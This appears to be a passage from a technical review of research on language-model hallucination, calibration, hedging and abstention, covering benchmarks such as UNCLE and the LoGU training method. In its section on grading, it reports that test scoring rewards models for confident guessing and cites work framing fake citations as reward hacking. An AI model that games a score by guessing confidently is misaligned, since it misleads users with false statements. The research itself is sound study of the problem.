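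Suppose two models both produce the 100 claims above. Model A gives every claim 70% confidence. Model B gives 95% to half of the claims and 45% to the other half, and on average 47.5 claims in the first half and 22.5 in the second are true. Both models are perfectly calibrated. Under the three-option rule, Model A qualifies all 100 claims, because 70% is below the 82% needed to assert a claim without qualification. Model B asserts the 50 claims it gives 95% and qualifies the rest. With the illustrative values, Model B's answer is worth about twice as much as Model A's, 43.5 against 22.

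The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Model B has 0.80. Some real models are close to Model A. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models and found that SmolLM3 stated a confidence of exactly 75 on 32–75% of items.

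Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the maximum possible.

### What it costs to withhold doubtful answers

Yona and colleagues argue that because confidence scores discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, withholding answers to remove errors also removes too many right ones. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that overlapped about as much as those in published results, and adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing wrong answers from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right ones. They estimated that this loss would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and would fall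 below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

Most of the AUROC figures found for factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. The task most like long answers was writing biographies, where GPT-4o-mini's AUROC reached only 0.68–0.72.

The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of its answers are wrong. The score distributions in the paper imply that to reduce that figure to 5%, a factual accuracy of 95%, the model would have to withhold far more of its right answers, about 97%.

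The loss also depends on how the scores are distributed, which AUROC does not determine. If higher confidence always means a higher chance of being right, the smallest possible loss from removing 80% of the errors is 1.8 − 2 × AUROC, which is 38% at an AUROC of 0.71 but only 10% at 0.85. The argument is therefore solid for models at the lower end of the published range and weaker for those at the upper end.

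Results from real models suggest a smaller cost than the simulation does. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined the question if they did not. The published scores imply these changes:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers removed |
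|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% | 33% |

In the simulation, removing 68% of the errors would also remove about 38% of the right answers, well above the 14–27% lost here. Every model still lost some right answers, as expected from the argument.

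### Faithful uncertainty as an alternative

Instead of withholding doubtful answers, Yona and colleagues propose that models give them with wording that matches the model's internal doubt. They call this faithful uncertainty. To estimate internal confidence in a claim, researchers ask the model the same question several times:

confidence = 1 − share of the repeated answers that contradict the claim

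They then estimate the claim's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it on the wording alone. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across the answer's claims. If four out of ten repeated answers contradict Brekke's birth date, confidence is 0.6. Stating the date flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, leaves a gap of 0.4. If readers take "probably" to mean about 0.65, adding the word narrows the gap to about 0.05.

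The main argument for faithfulness is that it is achievable. To remove all errors, a model would have to distinguish its true claims from its false ones. To be faithful, it only has to detect its own confidence, such as 0.6, and choose words that match, which requires only information inside the model. Yona and colleagues also argue that hedging keeps true answers that would be lost if the model withheld whatever it was unsure of.

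The second argument, unlike the first, assumes that the model's confidence matches how often its answers are true. Answers hedged at 60% confidence are useful to the reader because about 60% of them are true. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions and is wrong on 30. It can be perfectly faithful to its internal confidence by asserting all 100 answers, but the reader still gets 30 confident errors. Faithful hedging cannot address these "honest mistakes." It is only as useful as the model's internal confidence is informative, so poor discrimination limits hedging as well as withholding.

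They also write that the trade-off "dissolves" once hallucination is defined as confident error. Part of this improvement comes from the new definition alone, and the rest is a real gain in content. The trade-off becomes milder but does not disappear. In the example of 100 claims, a model that flags half of its true claims as uncertain leaves the reader with half as many firm true statements, no matter how faithfully the wording reflects the model's uncertainty.

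Faithfulness scores have another weakness as a measure of completeness. They average over the claims in an answer, and admitting a gap adds no claim about the subject. A model could replace every doubtful statement with "I am not sure" and still get a high score.

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers, and reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code in a long answer as uncertain without distracting the reader. They also consider the objection that models may already contain a reliable internal signal of truth that better methods could extract. If so, models could better tell their correct claims from their errors, and would lose few correct claims by withholding doubtful ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal covers the many obscure facts on which models make errors, and point out that existing truth detectors generalise poorly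 to new kinds of question.

Training a model to hedge is difficult in practice because the training examples are fixed, while the facts the model can recall can change during training. An example that says "I don't know" may therefore train it to hedge on a fact it can recall. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, regardless of its confidence.

### Grading that rewards guessing

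Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests discourage developers from training models to hedge and decline more, despite these benefits. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the two-option rule this means *u2* = 0, so the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. They prove that declining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

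"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations and a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. Because developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, a method that reduces errors can appear to make a model worse. For example, the agreement check above removed two-thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%.

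The argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that random guessing earns points on these tests even when the model knows nothing, while guessing on open questions earns points only if the model has some relevant information. For example, a blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. They trace the idea of penalising errors to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and their addition is to state the penalty. With a threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3, as in the example at the start of this section. With a penalty of 1, the agreement check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the question did not mention the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same kind of scoring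 as a training reward, and suggests penalties from 1 for homework help (a threshold of 0.5) to 100 for medical diagnosis (a threshold of 0.99).

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the whole explanation. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text and has no access to what it knows. In their view, better incentives could teach it to produce "I don't know" as one more pattern, but not when to produce it. They conclude that only an external system that checks claims against structured knowledge can eliminate hallucinations.

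Data from Kalai and colleagues count against the strong form of this view. When GPT-5-mini was free to decline SimpleQA questions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Declining removed 73% of its errors and 27% of its right answers. If the model had no usable information about its own knowledge, the two percentages would be about equal.

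The critics' doubt that incentives are enough has stronger support. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models in the agreement test scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar collapse on two difficult tests as penalties rise. The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, though other prompts worked better. With the first prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%.

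These studies tell models about a penalty but do not train them on it. Training might help more, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models with such a rule, cautions that the incentive does not ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. The 2025 argument attributes the problem to both incentives and missing knowledge but does not establish how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the argument does not separate the two causes experimentally.

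Kalai and colleagues suggest that a long answer such as a biography fits their framework if any falsehood makes the whole answer an error, though they add that it would be natural to count degrees of error. Under the all-or-nothing version, the thirty-claim biography described earlier has a 21% chance of being free of error, which is far below a threshold of 0.75, so the model should decline to write it.

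Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but the usual measures then create different incentives. Factual accuracy rewards dropping any claim that is less likely to be true than the answer's average claim. In an answer that is 90% accurate, that includes claims with an 85% chance of being true. While the answer has fewer than *K* correct claims, F1@K instead rewards adding more claims, including some that are probably false.

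If the checker ignores hedges, neither measure rewards hedging a claim over omitting it. To encourage hedged claims, a grader would have to give them partial credit when they are true and a small penalty when they are false. Kalai and colleagues do not specify how to do this, and say only that adapting existing tests to phrases such as "I would guess" would be desirable.

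## How well existing models mark what they do not know

Whether hedging can reduce errors with little loss of completeness depends on whether models hedge the claims they are likely to get wrong. Researchers can test this by asking a model for a long answer, telling it to hedge where it is unsure, and comparing the points it hedges with the points it cannot answer when asked directly.

### The UNCLE test

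Yang and colleagues built UNCLE for this purpose. It contains 3,932 requests for a paragraph about a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Each request lists the points to cover, and each point also has a short question with a known answer.

With an open request, one model might discuss a film's plot and another its awards, so they would hedge on different facts. A model could also skip a difficult point without penalty. UNCLE prevents both by using a fixed list of points and counting any point the long answer omits as incorrect.

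The test has three steps:

1. The model answers each short question five times, with some randomness so that its answers can vary. If at least one answer is right, the point counts as known. If all five are wrong, it counts as unknown.
2. The model writes the long answer, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of.
3. GPT-4o labels each point in the long answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

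Crossing known and unknown with the three labels gives a table of six cells, from which Yang and colleagues calculate five measures. Two of them, factual accuracy and uncertain accuracy, also appear in *LoGU*. The other three are:

Known-to-correct rate (KCR) = known points stated correctly / all known points

Unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR) = unknown points hedged / all unknown points

Expression accuracy (EA) = (known points stated correctly + unknown points hedged) / all points

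KCR measures coverage, or how many of the facts a model can supply appear as firm statements in its answer. A correct date marked "probably" counts as uncertain, so it lowers KCR as much as if the model had said it didn't know the date.

The five-answer rule is lenient because it counts a point as known if the model gets it right in at least one of five answers. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly each time will meet that standard about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), and a sensible hedge on the point will then count as a mistake. The points counted as unknown include misconceptions that the model repeats without any internal uncertainty. Even a model that reported its uncertainty perfectly would therefore score below 100% on both rates.

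### Results for ten older models

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the results for their long answers, including uncertain accuracy (UA), which is the share of hedges that fall on unknown points. It also gives the share of all points that were unknown, calculated from the three published rates.

| Model | KCR | UUR | UA | Unknown points | EA |
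|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87.9% | 2.1% | 32.3% | 25% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 | 87.2% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 15% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 25% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.5% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 26% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 1.1% | 41.2% | 38% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.4% | 0.8% | 40.0% | 23% | 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 42% | 46.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.4% | 1.9% | 37.2% | 27% | 61.0% |
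| Qwen2 7B | 79.9% | 4.0% | 57.8% | 51% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 84.7% | 2.8% | 44.3% | 32% | 58.8% |

The models stated 79–96% of known points correctly but hedged at most 6% of unknown ones, even though the prompt told them to express uncertainty.

Expression accuracy hides this failure because, for models that rarely hedge, it mostly measures how much they know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.0% while hedging only one in a hundred of the points it did not know. It knew about three-quarters of all the points and stated nearly all of those correctly, so it would still have scored 71.8% if it had hedged none of the unknown ones.

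UA also has to be compared with random hedging. If a model hedged at random, the share of its hedges that fell on unknown points would match the share of all points that are unknown. For GPT-4, 14% of hedges fell on unknown points, which made up 15% of all points, so its hedges carried almost no information. Claude did worse than random, with only 8% of its hedges on unknown points, which made up 25% of the total. Llama 3 70B did better, with 40% of its hedges on unknown points when 23% of all points were unknown, but it hedged so rarely that its hedges covered less than 1% of what it did not know.

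### Short questions and long answers

Yang and colleagues also asked each model about the same points in separate short questions, again telling it to express uncertainty. The models still hedged fewer than 6% of unknown points, though eight of the ten hedged slightly more of them than in long answers. They also stated more of the known points correctly, between 86% and 97%. Llama 3 8B stated 91.8% of points firmly in both formats and hedged fewer than 1% in both.

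Short-answer tests are therefore a reasonable guide to how rarely an unmodified model hedges, but a poor guide to what happens when researchers try to change its behavior. When the prompt for Llama 3 8B included ten example answers with suitable hedges, the model hedged 86% of unknown points in short answers but stopped answering most of what it knew, with a KCR of 23%. In long answers, the same technique raised hedging of unknown points only to 12.5% and left KCR at 76%.

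Training on long answers transferred to short ones better than the reverse. After training on long answers, Llama hedged 71% of unknown points in short answers, with a KCR of 61%. After training on short answers, it hedged only 13% of unknown points in long ones. So a method that works on single questions may do very little in a biography.

### What prompting and training cost

The published rates also show how many correct statements each method leaves in a long answer. The next table gives the implied results for Llama 3 8B per 100 requested points. The trained versions used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and the long-answer one follows the method of *LoGU*.

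| Method | Correct | Incorrect or missing | Hedged | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to hedge | 57 | 42 | 1 | 58.0% |
| Instruction and ten examples | 54 | 39 | 7 | 58.1% |
| Training on short answers | 51 | 39 | 11 | 56.7% |
| Training on both | 45 | 32 | 23 | 58.5% |
| Training on long answers | 38 | 36 | 26 | 51.5% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

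Training on long answers raised the share of unknown points that Llama hedged from 1.1% to 40.7%. Yang and colleagues present this as a large improvement, but KCR fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. Per 100 points, the answers contained 19 fewer correct statements but only 6 fewer errors, so factual accuracy also fell. EA barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%, because the gain in justified hedges almost offset the loss of known facts.

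The trade-off was better for Mistral 7B. Training on long answers cut its errors from 46 to 34 per 100 points and its correct statements from 52 to 39. Training on both kinds of answer cut errors to 29 and correct statements to 38. This mixed training raised factual accuracy by four percentage points but reduced the number of correct statements by more than a quarter.

Some of the lost facts may still appear in the answers as hedged claims, since UNCLE groups "probably 1974" with "I am not sure when". But the method that produced the long-answer version mostly teaches the model to admit what it doesn't know, so a reader is unlikely to recover many of the lost facts.

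### Does the wording match the model's confidence?

UNCLE judges a hedge by whether the model can supply the right answer. Yona and colleagues recommend faithful uncertainty, which instead requires the wording to match the model's internal confidence. The usual score for faithful uncertainty is cMFG.

A simple average of faithfulness would flatter a model that is confident about most questions and sounds certain about all of them. cMFG corrects for this. As Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, describe it, the calculation divides the confidence scale into *k* intervals of equal width and finds the average faithfulness *f* of the answers in each. Every interval then has equal weight, however few answers it contains:

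cMFG = (f1 + f2 + ... + fk) / k

A score of 1 means a model's wording matches its confidence perfectly, and researchers usually treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the scale. But a model that worded every claim as a fifty-fifty guess would score about 0.75, because the gap between wording and confidence would average only 0.25. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 are therefore weak evidence that a model hedges more when it is less confident.

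Gani and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They scored each step of that working on problems in mathematics, science, law and other fields. Because these models rarely have low internal confidence, the researchers used a variant, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence a model actually shows. They also estimated confidence in three ways:

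| Model | From hidden states | From word probabilities | From repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

These averages are well above 0.5, but 0.5 is not the baseline for cMFG*. A model whose confidence ranged evenly from 0.6 to 1 could score 0.8 by sounding certain every time. The results also depend heavily on how internal confidence is estimated. The rank correlation between a trace's decisiveness and its internal confidence was 0.63 with word probabilities and 0.10 with repeated sampling.

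The clearest result comes from comparing ordinary models with versions of them trained on long reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered the average decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence, measured from hidden states, stayed at about 0.92. Its cMFG*, calculated with that confidence measure, fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with cMFG* falling from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained models wrote more hesitations and corrections without being less confident internally. Prompts that asked for more faithful wording left cMFG* almost unchanged.

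Yona and colleagues cited earlier findings that reasoning models express their confidence better. The two results need not conflict, since a model can express needless doubt in its reasoning and still give a well-judged final answer. The final answer matters more for factual biographies, but Gani and colleagues did not score it separately.

A model might also use hedging words consistently but with its own meanings. If "perhaps" reliably accompanied 90% confidence, for example, a reader who knew this could still tell how confident the model was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence, estimated from repeated answers, across the sentences that contained it.

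The same phrase did not reliably express the same confidence across different sets of questions. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence in one set of questions to predict GPT-5's confidence on new questions, the average error was 0.11 for questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases had such similar averages that they hardly distinguished levels of confidence.

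Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across different sets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it chose "possibly" or "probably".

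### Hedging when nobody asks for it

People rarely tell a chatbot to express uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do without that instruction. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked only for accurate and concise answers, and two people rated the wording and correctness of the replies.

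The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but unhedged answers were still wrong too often to be relied on. Using the wording to distinguish right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

The published rates imply that about 200 of the 1,169 attempted answers had a hedge. If a reader ignored the hedged answers, the error rate would fall only from 44% to 40%, and the reader would lose 11% of the right answers.

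Removing the subject from a question made little difference to how often the models hedged. For 33.7% of the incomplete questions, they asked for clarification or declined to answer. They guessed on the rest, and their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

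The 75.3% figure somewhat overstates how many errors sounded certain, because the raters grouped words such as "likely" with plain statements. Many of the questions were also designed to trap models into repeating misconceptions, and 14 referred to answer options that the prompt did not show. These features affect the exact rates more than the general pattern, which agrees with UNCLE's finding that models hedge very few of the points they do not know. UNCLE suggests that the pattern extends to long answers, but Sadi and colleagues' percentages should not be applied to the individual claims in a biography, because a model writing a paragraph has many more places to hedge and can also leave out doubtful details.

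### Models as judges of their own claims

A model may state an error firmly but still label it incorrect when asked to check. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, split long answers into atomic claims and asked the model that wrote them to judge each one. Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct, and Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. Self-Unknown matters more for hedging because it measures errors that the model could have flagged.

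The models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, had Self-Unknown scores notably above zero, which means they could detect some of the errors they had just made. Their Self-Known scores were below 100%, so if they had hedged every claim they judged incorrect, they would have hedged some true claims too.

Models with higher Self-Unknown scores tended to write less factual answers, perhaps because weaker models make more obvious mistakes or reject more claims of every kind. Unsupported claims also became more common in the later sentences of an answer, even when the models' ability to judge their claims hardly changed. A model that hedged well would therefore need to hedge more often towards the end.

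### What the laboratories publish

Newer models make far fewer errors in ordinary use than the ones in UNCLE, but the laboratories' published figures seldom show whether hedging contributed. For GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, OpenAI used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for errors. It reported the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major error. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives the values:

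| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two rates for GPT-5.2 imply an average of at least seven claims per response, because the average number of errors per response cannot be smaller than the share of responses that contain one. We cannot tell from these rates how much higher the average number of claims might be, or whether GPT-5.2 made fewer true claims than GPT-5.1.

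OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It reports how often a new response contains any error and how often the response repeats the reported one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. A shorter response has fewer chances to contain an error, but the hallucination section reports neither the number of claims per response nor any measure of coverage. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

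OpenAI does account for length in the card's health tests, which give credit for meeting a list of criteria. It acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to meet them, and deducts points from answers over 2,000 characters. On the test for clinical professionals, Astra's score before this deduction rose from 64.1 to 68.2, while its average answer shortened from 3,228 to 3,185 characters. Astra is therefore unlikely to be avoiding errors just by leaving things out, at least on medical questions. However, the test does not count hedges.

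Tests of short factual questions show more clearly how often models answer wrongly instead of declining. On a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. This rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

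By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither had access to sources. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

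## An experiment in training models to admit what they do not know

In the UNCLE test, models hardly ever hedged, even when asked to. The obvious next step is to train them to do so. Yang and colleagues posted the best-known attempt, *LoGU* (Long-form Generation with Uncertainty), in October 2024, and it appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. In the abstract, they write that the method reduces hallucinations and "maintains the comprehensiveness of responses".

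They trained two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct from 2023 and Llama3-8B-Instruct from 2024, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both are old by the standards of late 2026 and get far more facts wrong than current assistants do, so the gains and losses below may differ in size for newer models.

The method trains models in two stages. The first addresses their tendency not to express doubt, and the second addresses their tendency to express it about things they know.

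### Building the training answers

The training data start from the model's own mistakes:

1. The model answers a question in its usual way, without hedges.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia or a Google search, as in *FActScore*.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the false claims as admitted gaps and leaves the true claims alone.
4. GPT-4o joins the claims into a fluent text. Its instructions are to include every claim on the list and add nothing else.

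In the third step, GPT-4o has instructions to avoid specific details, so the false birth date in Brekke's biography would disappear.

Too many hedges make an answer hard to read, so Yang and colleagues set a target ratio α, the share of hedges in the finished answer. If the original answer has *S* true claims and *W* false ones, the number of false claims that GPT-4o rewrites is

H = min(α / (1 − α) × S, W)

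They chose α = 0.2, which allows one hedge for every four true claims. The finished answer contains only the true claims and the hedges, so any false claim that GPT-4o does not rewrite as a hedge is left out. Brekke's biography has five true claims and three false ones, so it can have one hedge. The training answer might keep the five true claims, admit to not knowing her birth date, and omit her university and the year of her field guide.

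Most of the false claims in biographies are removed in this way. Mistral's original biographies averaged 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones. At those averages, the formula allows about four hedges, and the other 23 or so false claims are removed. LoGU therefore trains a model to omit claims as well as to hedge them, and on biographies it mostly trains the model to omit them.

The automatic steps also introduce mistakes, some of which teach a model to hedge true facts. In one published training example, the preferred answer credits Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz with developing calculus independently of Newton, then expresses doubt about whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". It also says that his contributions to physics and diplomacy are unclear, although he wrote on mechanics and served as a diplomat.

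### Two stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on these answers, with about 39,000 examples for Mistral and 37,000 for Llama 3. About three-quarters of the examples come from LongFact. They show the model what hedged answers look like, but include no deliberate examples of misplaced hedges.

The second stage, DPO, supplies them. GPT-4o makes another version of each answer with the treatment reversed: it turns some of the true claims into hedges and keeps all the false ones. The same ratio applies, and the remaining true claims drop out. Each question then has three answers, ranked from best to worst:

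- the true claims, with hedges in place of some false ones
- the original answer
- the false claims, with hedges in place of some true ones

These give three pairs per question. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [g(better) − g(worse)])

Here *g* is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the first stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its first-stage version. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

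The answers in a pair differ in which claims they make as well as where they hedge. The best version of Brekke's biography contains all five true claims, while the worst states none of them firmly. The second stage can therefore teach a model which kinds of fact to include, as well as which to hedge.

Yang and colleagues adjusted only a small set of weights added to the models' attention layers. Earlier research had linked stored facts to other layers, so they expected this to change how the models express their knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

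### Accuracy and errors

The main tests use three sets of questions: Bios, which asks for biographies of 500 people; LongFact, with 1,140 questions; and WildHallu, with 7,917 entities that people had asked chatbots about. The training questions come from the same three collections. A fourth set, ASQA, consists of ambiguous factual questions and was not used in training.

| Model and questions | Factual accuracy | Errors per answer | UA after training |
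|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 38.8% → 65.4% | 27.9 → 6.5 | 80.7% |
| Mistral, LongFact | 86.2% → 91.3% | 4.6 → 2.1 | 54.6% |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 71.5% → 84.4% | 8.3 → 3.5 | 61.8% |
| Mistral, ASQA | 71.3% → 84.3% | 4.0 → 1.6 | 68.9% |
| Llama 3, Bios | 51.9% → 71.4% | 20.4 → 4.8 | 70.9% |
| Llama 3, LongFact | 85.5% → 91.5% | 7.5 → 2.4 | 47.5% |
| Llama 3, WildHallu | 74.4% → 86.0% | 6.2 → 2.7 | 52.8% |
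| Llama 3, ASQA | 77.9% → 87.3% | 3.9 → 2.0 | 55.2% |

Accuracy rose and errors fell in every row. For Mistral, errors fell by 77% on Bios, 54% on LongFact and 58% on WildHallu.

UA, the share of hedges that fall on points the model does not know, is highest on Bios, where random hedging would also score well. About 61% of the claims in Mistral's original biographies were false, so random hedging might score around 61%, compared with the trained model's 81%. On LongFact, only 14% of the original claims were false, so a UA of 55% is much further above chance.

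One weakness of the evaluation is that GPT-4o also graded the answers. A model can therefore improve its score by learning which claims GPT-4o tends to reject, whether or not they are false.

### How many correct claims remain

For Mistral, Yang and colleagues also give the average number of correct claims per answer on the three main sets. For Llama 3 they do not, but the number follows from the definition of factual accuracy:

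correct claims = errors × FA / (1 − FA)

For Mistral before training, the formula gives 17.7, 28.4 and 20.8 correct claims, the same as the published counts. After training, it gives 12.4, 21.9 and 18.9, which are within 0.1 of the published 12.3, 21.8 and 18.9. The formula is therefore accurate enough to use for Llama 3 and for ASQA.

The next table also includes F1@K, with *K* set to the average number of correct claims in the original answers. The original answers therefore get full recall, and the trained answers get lower recall if they contain fewer correct claims.

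| Model and questions | Correct claims per answer | Change | Correct claims lost per error avoided | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 17.7 → 12.3 | −31% | 0.3 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | −23% | 2.7 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | −9% | 0.4 | 0.83 → 0.88 |
| Mistral, ASQA | 9.9 → 8.4 | −16% | 0.6 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3, Bios | 22.0 → 12.1 | −45% | 0.6 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
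| Llama 3, LongFact | 43.9 → 25.4 | −42% | 3.6 | 0.92 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3, WildHallu | 18.1 → 16.5 | −9% | 0.5 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| Llama 3, ASQA | 13.7 → 13.9 | +2% | none | 0.88 → 0.93 |

(Only the first three rows of correct claims are published counts. The other figures are calculations from published averages, and F1@K calculated this way can differ from the average of the scores for individual answers.)

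Training reduced the number of correct claims asserted in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Llama 3 on ASQA, where errors fell by almost half with no loss of correct claims. Both models lost few correct claims on WildHallu but many on LongFact, where Llama 3 lost more than 18 per answer while avoiding about five errors.

If we give hedges no value, LoGU improves Mistral's LongFact answers only if a false statement does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good. For Llama 3, the figure is 3.6. In the other rows, LoGU improves the answers even if a false statement does somewhat less harm than a true one does good.

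The comparison also depends on *K*. On LongFact, Mistral's trained answers would score higher than its original ones if *K* were below about 23. The trained model might therefore suit someone who wants a short overview, but it leaves out facts that someone who wants a full account would need.

These effects are hard to detect from the length of the answers. Mistral's answers became 36% shorter on Bios, 2% shorter on LongFact and 26% longer on WildHallu, and contained fewer correct claims on all three.

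### Prompting for doubt as an alternative

Yang and colleagues compared LoGU with four ways of prompting a model that had no LoGU training. The simplest is an instruction to express uncertainty about anything unfamiliar. Two others add ten example answers, either alone or each paired with an unhedged version. In the fourth, the model revises its first answer.

The same formula shows that the simple instruction cut Mistral's correct claims on LongFact from 28.4 to 14.2 and Llama 3's from 43.9 to 22.3. The instruction also halved both models' correct claims on ASQA. Accuracy on LongFact rose by only two to four points. With the same *K* as before, Mistral's F1@K on LongFact fell from 0.93 to 0.64, a much larger drop than LoGU caused.

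This is surprising, since a similar instruction had little effect on the models in UNCLE. But UNCLE's questions list the points to cover, while LongFact's let the model choose, so the instruction may simply have led the models to write less. We cannot tell whether it did, because the published results don't give the length of these answers or how many hedges they contain.

Some of the prompts also include examples that leave information out. In a published example about a Kenyan health website, the "good" answer contains no hedge and is simply shorter than the "bad" one. In the example for revising an answer, the revised version drops a drug lord's date and place of birth without mentioning that they are missing.

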